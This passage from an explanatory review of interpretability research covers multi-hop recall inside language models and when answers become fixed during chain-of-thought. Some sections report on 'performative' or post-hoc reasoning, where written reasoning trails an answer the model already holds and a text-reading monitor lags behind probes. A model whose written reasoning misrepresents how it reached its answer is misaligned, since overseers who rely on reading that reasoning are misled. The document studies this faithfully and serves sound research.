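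When the model wrongly answered with the bridge, it drew more heavily on the position of the first relation. It extracted Maria from "mother" at about layer 28, which left only layers 28–31 to find Maria's spouse. Those layers raised the score for Leopold, but the extraction had already raised Maria's by more. This only partly supports the idea that models hop too late, because the late layers do hold some of the second fact but don't raise Leopold's score enough to overtake Maria's.

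### When the answer appears before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenged the hop-by-hop account in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using longer questions. They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and Llama 3-8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark that has up to four hops per question and records every intermediate fact. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both in full and one hop at a time. Then they ran Patchscopes at the subject and at the last token, and noted the earliest layer at which each entity became readable.

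| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3-8B | 2 | 609 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3-8B | 3 | 330 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4 | 275 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Liu and colleagues use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where the final answer becomes readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge does at the subject. By these averages, it happens only in Llama 3's four-hop questions, where the answer becomes readable at layer 4.2 and the bridge at layer 5.6. GPT-J shows no inversion for any number of hops. Readings from shallow layers are noisy, so the researchers also filtered out the text that least resembled the question. This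 reduced Llama 3's gap from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with another.

Counting individual questions makes the effect look more common. Among the questions where both entities became readable at some point in Llama 3, the answer became readable first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of the 116 four-hop questions. At the last token of four-hop questions, the whole chain became readable in reverse order in Llama 3, starting with the answer, then the third bridge (layer 6.1), the second (13.2) and the first (19.4).

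To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose that shallow MLP layers recall many facts related to the text so far, including facts from later in the chain, and that deeper attention layers then extract the relevant one. They call this recall-and-extract. A model can reach the answer through the chain or by recalling it directly, and its chance of answering correctly is roughly the sum over the two routes:

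P(answer) ≈ P(chain) · *q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₖ + P(direct) · *d*

Here *q*₁ to *q*ₖ are the chances that each hop succeeds, and *d* is the chance that direct recall gives the right answer. Suppose a model uses each route half the time, each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, and *d* is 0.5. Direct recall then accounts for 44% of correct answers to two-hop questions and 55% of correct answers to four-hop ones, because longer chains fail more often. The table covers only correct answers, so it would show a larger share of direct recall at four hops even if the model used direct recall equally often for both kinds of question.

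### Inference, association or artefact?

An answer readable at layer 4 is unlikely to come from four successive lookups, because in Biran and colleagues' tests of the same model, even the first bridge did not become readable until layer 8.9 on average. Two explanations remain, and both are probably partly right.

One shortcut is association, which could link "Superstition" directly to Lula. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) also warns about guessing. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may ignore the actress and name a country that is a good guess for any question about the Olympics. The paper recommends excluding questions that a model might guess without the subject, and questions whose subject and answer often occur together. Liu and colleagues checked that the model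 could recall each single fact, but this does not exclude questions it could also answer by a shortcut.

The other explanation is that the reading tool, Patchscopes, may sometimes name the right entity by accident. The earliest readable layer is the first of many attempts to succeed, so a single accidental match can determine it. If Patchscopes had a 5% chance of an accidental match at each layer, it would have at least one in the first five layers for 23% of questions. Liu and colleagues warn that shallow readings often contain common entities such as countries and cities. Their filters remove off-topic text, but would rarely remove a country when the question is about where someone comes from.

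The intervention results don't fit a strong version of the claim either. Liu and colleagues took activations from a run with a scrambled subject and copied them into the normal run, one place at a time. In GPT-J, disturbing shallow activations at the last few tokens did more damage than disturbing the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. Disturbing the same activations did much less damage in Llama 3. So Llama 3, whose averages show the inversion, seems to depend less on its early last-token activations than GPT-J does. In both models, the answer became much more readable at the last token in deep layers, and disturbing deep attention there had a clear effect, as expected under the hop-by-hop account.

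The best evidence about the order of the steps comes from swapping concepts inside the model rather than reading them out. In the Claude experiments, replacing the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than replacing the answer. Those questions had two hops, and nobody has shown the same for questions with four.

### Heads that carry the bridge

If one position finds the bridge and another uses it, attention has to move it between them. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, searched for the responsible heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 5,120 heads each. They asked two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and used only questions for which the model knew both facts and failed when part of the question was missing. Each head received a score:

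score = *z*(first hop) + *z*(two hops) − *z*(second hop)

Each *z* measures how much the head matters for that kind of question relative to other heads. Subtracting the last term lowers the score of heads that matter just as much when the question already names the bridge. The researchers kept heads that scored highly in all five languages and whose removal lowered the probability of the right answer. That left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, about 1% of the total.

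Ablating the general heads reduced the typical probability of the right answer by a factor of 2.3 to 7.9, depending on the model and language. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced it by a factor of at most 1.05. Kim and colleagues also tested questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, where it evidently had the facts. Doubling the output of the general heads corrected 37–52% of these errors in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, while doubling random heads corrected about 10% and 5%, respectively.

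In Llama, the heads cluster in layers 14–38 of 80. This matches Biran and colleagues' finding for the closely related LLaMA 3 70B, where information reached the last position at about layer 29. Qwen also has 80 layers, but its heads cluster in layers 47–57, so a location found in one model doesn't reliably predict the location in another.

It is less certain that these heads specifically carry the *bridge*. The two-hop term alone almost determines the ranking (its correlation with the full score is 0.96), so the method may mostly select heads that matter for answering such questions in general. Ablating any set of important heads would do more damage than ablating random ones. A better test would compare the damage to two-hop and single-hop questions, but the group ablations used only two-hop questions. The researchers used Patchscopes to look for the bridge, but only for a second group of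 heads specific to one language, and they read the whole layer's activation rather than the head's own output.

### Are recall and reasoning separate?

In the hop-by-hop account, similar lookups happen at different depths. A stronger claim is that models have separate components for recalling facts and for reasoning with them. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling the components most active in recall lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%.

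That is the pattern expected from separate components, but the study had only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. The paper places recall in early layers and reasoning in deep ones, yet its cross-validation identified layers 1, 2 and 18 out of 28 as specialised for reasoning. Some of its reasoning questions also state all the facts needed to answer them. One states that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The contrast may therefore be between retrieving a fact from the weights and copying one from the prompt.

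Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested GPT-2 Large on 100 two-hop questions from MQuAKE. They intervened on one attention head at a time and measured its effects on the bridge entity and the final answer separately. Heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than heads that mainly affected the answer, but many heads affected both. This is stronger evidence that the model finds the bridge entity before the answer than that it uses separate sets of heads for the two steps.

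### Computing over dots

Models can also compute at positions that carry no content, whereas the positions that mattered in the work described so far held a word of the question or came directly after it. Greenblatt found that padding a question with a meaningless count improved Gemini's answers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens during such padding in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

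With filler (dots, numbers or letters) between the question and the place for the answer, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on chains of small equations. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, it rose only from 21% to 24%, though Kimi's rose by eight points. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses the filler positions to process what it has just read.

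In the two-fact sums, the logit lens showed DeepSeek's first number most clearly at the first few filler dots and the second number at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

To test whether the answer depends on this content, Brauer and colleagues copied the key-value cache from one question to another at the filler positions only. This cache stores the vectors through which later positions read earlier ones. When the two questions differed in the first of the two facts, copying the cache for the whole filler region of 50 dots moved the donor question's answer up 70 places in the model's ranking of possible outputs. Copying only the 12 positions where that fact was most readable moved it up 65 places, and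 copying the remaining 41 positions moved it 12. This is unusually good evidence that the model uses the fact at the positions where it is readable.

Even so, the model rarely adopted the donor's answer completely. With one fact and 100 dots, it did so in 13% of cases. In the equation task, the transplant changed the answer in 35% of cases, but the model completely adopted the donor's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes came from the transplant disrupting the model.

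The researchers also tried to recover the hidden numbers without knowing what to look for. They pooled the logit lens readings over the filler and gave the top 50 tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not seen the question. Sonnet named both numbers of DeepSeek's two-fact sums in 82% of cases, while the two highest-ranked numbers in the list were correct in only 35%. Some of that difference came from Sonnet's own inference. When the researchers replaced both correct numbers in the list with random ones, Sonnet still named the right pair 39% of the time, presumably because words like "tungsten" remained. In the equation task, where the words offered no clues, the highest-ranked numbers were already correct in 82% of cases, and Sonnet barely improved on that.

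On the equations, when the model was given filler dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as without filler, but spread over many positions. When the model reasoned in writing, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to give the model more room for its usual single-pass computation, without letting it take more steps in sequence. The comparison is visual and covers one task, but it is consistent with the fact that dots add no layers.

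### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models gain extra steps without writing words. Coconut takes the vector from the last layer and feeds it back as the next input, instead of turning it into a token. CODI does something similar, and learns by matching its activations to those of a model that reasons in text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied both designs with six such vector steps, using models of up to 4 billion parameters.

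They first set one step's vector to zero and let the model continue. On school mathematics problems, this changed the answer in 10–20% of cases or more for several models. On common-sense questions, it changed the answer in mostly under 10% of cases. The effect varied from step to step and often peaked in the middle. Stronger models changed their answers less. A small effect doesn't prove that a step was unused, since other steps may hold the same information. A vector of zeros also never occurs in normal use.

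The next experiment stopped the model early and made it answer. Of the common-sense questions the model could solve, it got nearly all right within the first few steps. In mathematics, the number solved often kept growing up to the sixth step. These counts include any question the model got right at least once, so a lucky early guess on a multiple-choice question still counts even if the model later switches to a wrong answer.

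Steps also influenced each other differently in the vector models than in written reasoning. When Li and colleagues disturbed a step of written reasoning, the main effect was usually on the next step. In the vector models, the effect often bypassed the next step and reached a later one, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early step directly to the last. Six vector steps are therefore not simply six consecutive hops, and their order does not show the order in which the model combines facts.

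It is also unclear when such a model settles on an answer. For yes-or-no questions on which repeated runs disagreed, Li and colleagues measured the probability of the less favoured answer at each step, which is 0.5 for an even split and approaches 0 as the model favours one answer more strongly. When they scored the two answers in a fixed answer template, this probability was low from the first step, as if the model had already decided. It was much higher when they instead placed each step's vector in a separate prompt and read off the next-token probabilities, and it dropped clearly only at the last step. The vectors seem to keep information about the rejected answer even when the model would already favour the other one if stopped.

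## When the answer settles during written reasoning

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This text can be thousands of tokens long, so researchers can ask at which token or sentence the final answer became fixed. The wording doesn't reliably show this, because a model may be able to give its final answer long before writing it down, or may write down a candidate answer that it later drops.

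### Two ways to date an answer

In one method, forced answering, researchers cut off a finished chain of thought after some sentence, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's answer and its probability. They repeat this after every sentence to see how the answer develops.

A model forced to answer early may give a different answer from the one it ends up with. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) looks at how models interpret "some", which usually means "some but not all" in everyday speech but only "at least one" in logic. EXAONE-Deep chose the everyday reading in 61.5% of cases when cut off after 128 tokens, but in only 17.9% by the end of its reasoning. Forcing an answer can also fail to produce a valid one, as happened with many of the shortened texts from another model, Qwen3.5-9B. The results for that model cover only the texts that did lead to a valid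 answer.

Cutting a model's written reasoning can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the missing content. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Shortening its reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the removed reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without any reasoning, the model chose to speak almost every time, and disturbing the format pushed it towards that default. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning pulled decisions back towards the original ones, so the content mattered, but less than the results of shortening alone suggested.

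The other method trains a probe to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations, without changing the text. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, first tried ordinary probes, which read the activation at a single token. These did little better than chance at any layer or position. A model usually doesn't need to represent its answer, such as option B, at a token in the middle of an ordinary phrase. Information about the answer seems to be concentrated at particular tokens, whose positions vary from text to text.

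Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which reads the activations at all tokens so far and learns which ones to rely on. In outline, it computes

answer scores = *W* · (*a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₜ*h*ₜ)

where *h*₁ to *h*ₜ are the activations at one layer up to token *t*, and *W* is a learned matrix with one row per answer option. The weights *a*₁ to *a*ₜ add up to 1, and an activation gets a large weight if it matches a pattern that the probe learned in training. If one token in 500 carries the answer, the probe can give that token most of the weight and ignore the others. The researchers trained it on texts cut at random points, so the same probe works anywhere in a chain of thought. It succeeded where the single-token probes had failed, in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of those in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

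This probe can use earlier tokens, so it can keep outputting an answer that only a much earlier token encoded. It is better for finding when an answer first becomes available than for showing which token the model is relying on at a given moment.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared the two methods with a third that used only the text. They gave another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reasoning so far and asked which answer the first model had settled on, if any. This monitor stands in for a careful reader. If the probe and forced answering identify the final answer well before the monitor does, the first model could have given that answer before its text revealed it.

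The researchers ran all three methods on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 texts by DeepSeek-R1, the probe assigned the final answer a probability of at least 90% at the first step and every step after it. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

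Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning, in which a model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working on the question. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe assigned more than 90% probability to option B before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

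To measure the pattern, they divided each text into steps of 5% of its length, fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and compared the slopes:

performativity rate = average of | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole text, while the monitor's rises from 0.45 to 0.95. If the slopes are measured over the whole text, they are 0.1 and 0.5, and the rate is 0.4. A rate near 0 means each new stretch of text raises both accuracies by about the same amount.

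| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, so hard questions do not always bring the rate close to zero. The rate also compares how much the probe and the monitor improve, not how accurate they are. If the probe stayed 40 points ahead throughout, the rate would be 0 even though much would be missing from the text. There was no such gap for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, where the probe and the monitor also started close together.

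The two sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, but a comparison on MMLU alone supports the same conclusion. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. At the start of the text, the probe could read the answer more accurately in larger models. In the smallest, it began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. When the answer becomes readable seems to depend on whether the question is easy for the particular model.

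The measurements show that the model could have given the same answer earlier. They cannot establish that the written reasoning was a show put on for a reader, as the word "performative" suggests. The size of the gap also depends on the monitor, which the researchers allowed to reply that the text did not yet settle the question. A monitor that gave this reply more often would make the same text look more performative.

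### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to look for the single sentence at which the answer settles. They tested three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

They split each chain of thought into sentences and forced an answer before the first sentence and after every one. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's confidence in whichever answer it favours after sentence *i*. The gain from that sentence is

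Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain. If the confidence starts at 0.20 and is 0.22, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.93 after the first four sentences, the gains are 0.02, 0.03, 0.65 and 0.03, and the boundary is the third sentence.

Across 3,119 texts by gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This is evidence of an abrupt change, which the definition alone does not show because every text has a largest gain. The confidence was also usually close to either its starting level or its final level.

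The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after only 13–23% of the text, depending on the set of problems, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. In every text analysed, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels. The text after the boundary often contains hedging and rechecking. Scalena and colleagues call this text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

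A sudden rise in confidence could also lead to a wrong answer that the model later drops, so the researchers sorted the sentences of each text into three stages, which were no confident answer, a confident answer that differs from the final one, and the final answer. Many texts by gpt-oss-20b went straight from no answer to the final one. Others passed through one or more provisional answers, to which the model gave an average probability of 0.69. On MATH-500, the texts with provisional answers were more than twice as long as the direct ones, at 688 tokens against 306. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to share their provisional answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, so these answers seem to result from the problem rather than from chance variation between attempts. After the boundary, almost all forced answers matched the final one.

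### Corrupting the numbers

Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. They took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, raised or lowered a random share of the numbers by 1 to 5, and forced the model to answer. They either kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers there, or kept the whole text and corrupted only numbers after the boundary.

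| Share of numbers changed | Answers that survive, corrupted before the boundary | Answers that survive, corrupted after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. The model still had an intact derivation to use when the researchers corrupted the later text, but not when they corrupted the earlier text. The later text also had some influence, since corrupting half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

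A more serious problem is that a model may copy an answer it finds in the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed this with worked solutions to school mathematics problems, most of which end with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points when just the answer line had been removed first. When correct working ended in a wrong answer line, models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the correct answer. The original test would therefore have suggested that the crucial computation happened in the last third, even though the models were mostly copying the stated answer.

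If the boundary sentence is where gpt-oss-20b first writes its answer down, copying could explain both the jump in confidence and the damage from corrupting the numbers. The boundary would still be a real event in the text, but the model might have computed the answer in earlier sentences. Garcia found that copying weakens as models get larger. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line in 30% of cases and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%, so it is unclear how strongly the problem affects gpt-oss-20b.

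### What the selection leaves out

Scalena and colleagues excluded texts in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also excluded texts in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, because the two answers would be hard to tell apart.

These filters remove the cases that Boppana and colleagues found most performative, in which the answer was available at the start. Gemma's early boundary is therefore more surprising than it looks, since it comes from problems on which the model needed to write something. The filters also ensure that confidence rises a long way in every remaining text, though not that it does so within one sentence. Because of this selection, the result cannot show how common sharp boundaries are in reasoning generally, and it provides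 little evidence about reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

Forced answering adds uncertainty because the added phrase pushes the model to commit when it might have gone on considering alternatives. A boundary measured in whole sentences also can't locate the change within a sentence. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also warn against treating the later text as useless, because it could adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions.

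*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a later estimate of when reasoning stops mattering. It looks for the step after which further steps have a negligible or harmful effect on the answer, and places it about 85% of the way through school mathematics solutions and 70–100% of the way through a set of logic problems. The models and tasks were different, and the last step with a noticeable effect should come later than the step with the largest effect. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that the steps after the largest jump have no effect on the answer.

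The boundary can also be located from activations, though only approximately. Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes on MATH-500 to recognise the three stages. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe signalled the final answer at or shortly after the boundary in 92% of texts, but at the exact sentence in only 27%. For Qwen3-14B the figures were 98% and 4%. The probe for Gemma did worse, missing the boundary altogether in 25% of texts. The probes also worked on the other sets of problems, well enough to be used to stop a model early.

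### Decisions readable before the reasoning begins

Sometimes the answer is readable before the model has written anything. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), the small model Gemma-3-4B was asked a question about a landmark in Australia and told to think step by step. At the question mark, the J-lens ranked the answer, "Canberra", first from layer 25 of 34 onwards, before the model had written even "Australia" in its reasoning. The landmark was not in Canberra, so the ranking did not just reflect the landmark's location.

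Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this systematically on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they trained a probe on the activation at the colon to predict the answer the model would give after its reasoning. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows these scores and the benefit of written reasoning for Gemma 2 9B.

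| Task | AUC before reasoning, five models | Gemma 2 9B's accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The final answer was least readable on logical deduction, where reasoning helped this model most. Cox and colleagues use the term "pre-committed" for an answer determined before the reasoning.

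They then added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, more often than adding a perpendicular vector of the same length. The written reasoning frequently changed to match the new answer. In one case, the model justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises remained true but the new conclusion did not follow from them.

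These interventions don't quite show that a decision made at the colon caused the answer. The researchers added the direction at every later token, including the answer token, so they may have changed the answer directly. A pre-committed answer can also still change. On the anachronism questions, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of those answers. In a test on one reasoning model, Cox and colleagues could sometimes predict the answer but had little success in changing it.

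Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether the models would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first token of reasoning, a probe predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests. About 5% of the way into the text, the probe's score fell, but it recovered by the end. The early and late predictions agreed in more than 80% of cases.

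At the strongest setting, pushing activations along the corresponding direction changed 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of the push. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one example, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was a volume control. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. Under the intervention, the model's written reasoning described setting the volume as a way of playing the song, and the model set the volume to 100.

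A high score before the reasoning may partly reflect the prompt. Some requests came with no tools, and a probe could predict correctly by detecting this instead of a decision. To account for this, Mendi and Bent compared their probe with one given only the conversation's text. Before Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the activations predicted its choice to speak or stay silent with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the text alone. After the reasoning, the AUC was 0.976, but by then the probe may have been reading the conclusion the model had just written. When they trained the same model to decide without reasoning, its decision was readable at the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, against 0.621 from the text. So the method can detect an early decision, and there was very little sign of one when the model was going to reason.

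### Answers computed along the way

On problems that require several dependent steps, there is little evidence that models reach the answer early. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used small arithmetic puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out each step, first finding that B is 5 and then that A is 6. All puzzles of one type had the same layout, so each token position had the same role in every puzzle of that type. The researchers could therefore train a separate single-token probe for every position and layer, which would not work on free-form reasoning.

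Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the best probe before the reasoning began identified the value of A in only 18–26% of puzzles, while the best probe during the reasoning identified it in 93–100%. Even B, which takes one addition to compute, was readable beforehand in only 29–67% of puzzles. Each value became readable around when the model wrote it down.

Patching supported the same account. In Qwen2.5-7B, Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from a different puzzle. Replacing them in the written reasoning could change the final answer to the other puzzle's answer, while replacing them in the original question had little effect. The activations that mattered were mostly in the equation the model was writing or in the most recent equation that stated a value it needed.

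The prompts included three worked examples in this format, so every intermediate result had a set place in the text. Models of this size can surely add 2 and 3 in a single pass, yet they often did not seem to do so until the text reached that step. The experiment shows what models do when prompted to work step by step, and may understate what they could compute in advance.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a similarly short planning horizon on other tasks. For each layer, they trained a small network to predict the final answer from a single activation. In one task, a model had to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Prediction accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted, and exceeded 90% only after the last digit. On easier tasks, a rough signal of the answer appeared early but became stable only near the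 end. Reading one activation at a time may miss some early information, as it did for Boppana and colleagues. That is less of a worry for the counting task, because the models scored close to chance when they had to answer without reasoning.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Kudo and colleagues point out that most of the questions Cox and colleagues used can be answered from general knowledge, and that the early probes were weakest on logical deduction, the task most like arithmetic. We would expect both results if a model can have an answer ready before the written reasoning only when a single forward pass is enough.

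### The word about to be written

All the probes in these studies predicted the model's eventual answer or decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) objected that a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its activation must contain the information needed to produce that name. If that candidate happens to be the final answer, a probe that has only detected the next word will seem to have detected a decision.

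The researchers used logic puzzles with several possible answers to separate the name Qwen3.5-4B was about to write from its final answer. They chose the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and used only cases in which it had not yet named the right one and later answered correctly, so the next name and the final answer always differed. They trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer, both from the same activations at this token. The probes identified the next name in 96.6% of cases and the final answer in 22.1%.

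Guessing would have given 23.4% and 18.6%. The first figure is higher because the next name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had merely learned to avoid the right answer would choose among *K* − 1 names instead of *K*. Han and colleagues subtract these baselines to get what they call the emission gap:

gap = (accuracy for next name − average of 1/(*K* − 1)) − (accuracy for final answer − average of 1/*K*)

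Here it is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.58.

The probe could reliably read the final answer only just before the model wrote it. It identified the answer in 18% of cases sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39% at four tokens before, and 86% at one token before. Two tokens after the mention, the rate was back to 39%. A study that sampled only the token just before the mention would have reported a strong result.

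A weak probe could also explain the low score for the final answer. To check, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations and retrained the probe. It then identified the answer in 97.5% of cases at full strength and 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, compared with 22.1% without the signal. So the probe would have detected a fairly faint signal of this type, though the model may represent its answer along a direction the test did not cover. The separation appeared at every layer tested from 20 to 32, not just the last.

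Han and colleagues also replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer hardly ever changed. They treat this experiment as exploratory because the activation just before a word is bound to influence that word. A separate attempt to steer the model along the probe's direction failed its own check, so its results are inconclusive.

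They also report a counterexample, from an experiment whose rules they fixed in advance. They let Qwen3-8B reason at length about MMLU questions and used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. They then compared how well the probe predicted the final answer and the next option letter in the text, wherever the two differed. The final answer was much easier to predict. At layer 22, the probe beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 for the next letter. Before the text had mentioned any option, the lead for the final answer was already 40 points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer in 80% of cases and the correct one in 12%, so it was predicting the model's choice rather than solving the question.

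The counterexample supports the finding that answers to easy questions can be readable early. So does forced answering, which doesn't depend on a probe and gave similar results to the probe in DeepSeek-R1. The objection is weaker against probes that read the prompt before any reasoning, because the next word there is usually not the answer. It applies most directly to a sudden rise in a probe's accuracy within the text, such as the one Xu and colleagues saw near the end of the counting task. That rise could mean that the model is reaching its answer or that it is preparing to write it, and in many texts the two happen almost together.

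Nobody knows yet why the next word dominated in one setting and the final answer in the other, because the model, task, tokens and probe all differed between them. The final answer also dominated in an exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, which suggests that the choice of model does not fully explain the difference. Han and colleagues tried to test both models on both tasks, but could not complete the comparison because the attention probes for the next name did not train properly on the logic puzzles. They recommend that anyone who uses a probe to determine when a model reaches a decision also train a second probe to predict the next candidate from the same activations.

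## Whether sudden changes of course are insights

Much of the interest in "aha" moments in language models goes back to one passage in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced its reasoning model. An early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. It wrote out its working, and training rewarded it when the final answer was correct and in the required format. Partway through this training, the model worked on a problem that asks, for *a* > 1, for the sum of the real solutions of

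√(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*

The model squared both sides of the equation twice and reached *x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + (*a*² − *a*) = 0. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation.

In psychology, insight usually means that a solver reaches an impasse, then restructures the problem by seeing its parts in a new way, and the solution follows suddenly. A pause and a fresh start are usually not enough. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) cites the classic example of Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, which stacked boxes to reach bananas.

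DeepSeek's problem has a solution of this kind. The equation is of fourth degree in *x* but only of second degree in *a*. If *a* is treated as the unknown, the equation factors into (*a* − *x*² − *x* − 1)(*a* − *x*² + *x*) = 0, and the only valid solution is *x* = (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2. In the published passage, the model doesn't find this or any other new view of the problem. After the "aha", it rechecks its work, squaring both sides just as it did before, and the excerpt ends without an answer.

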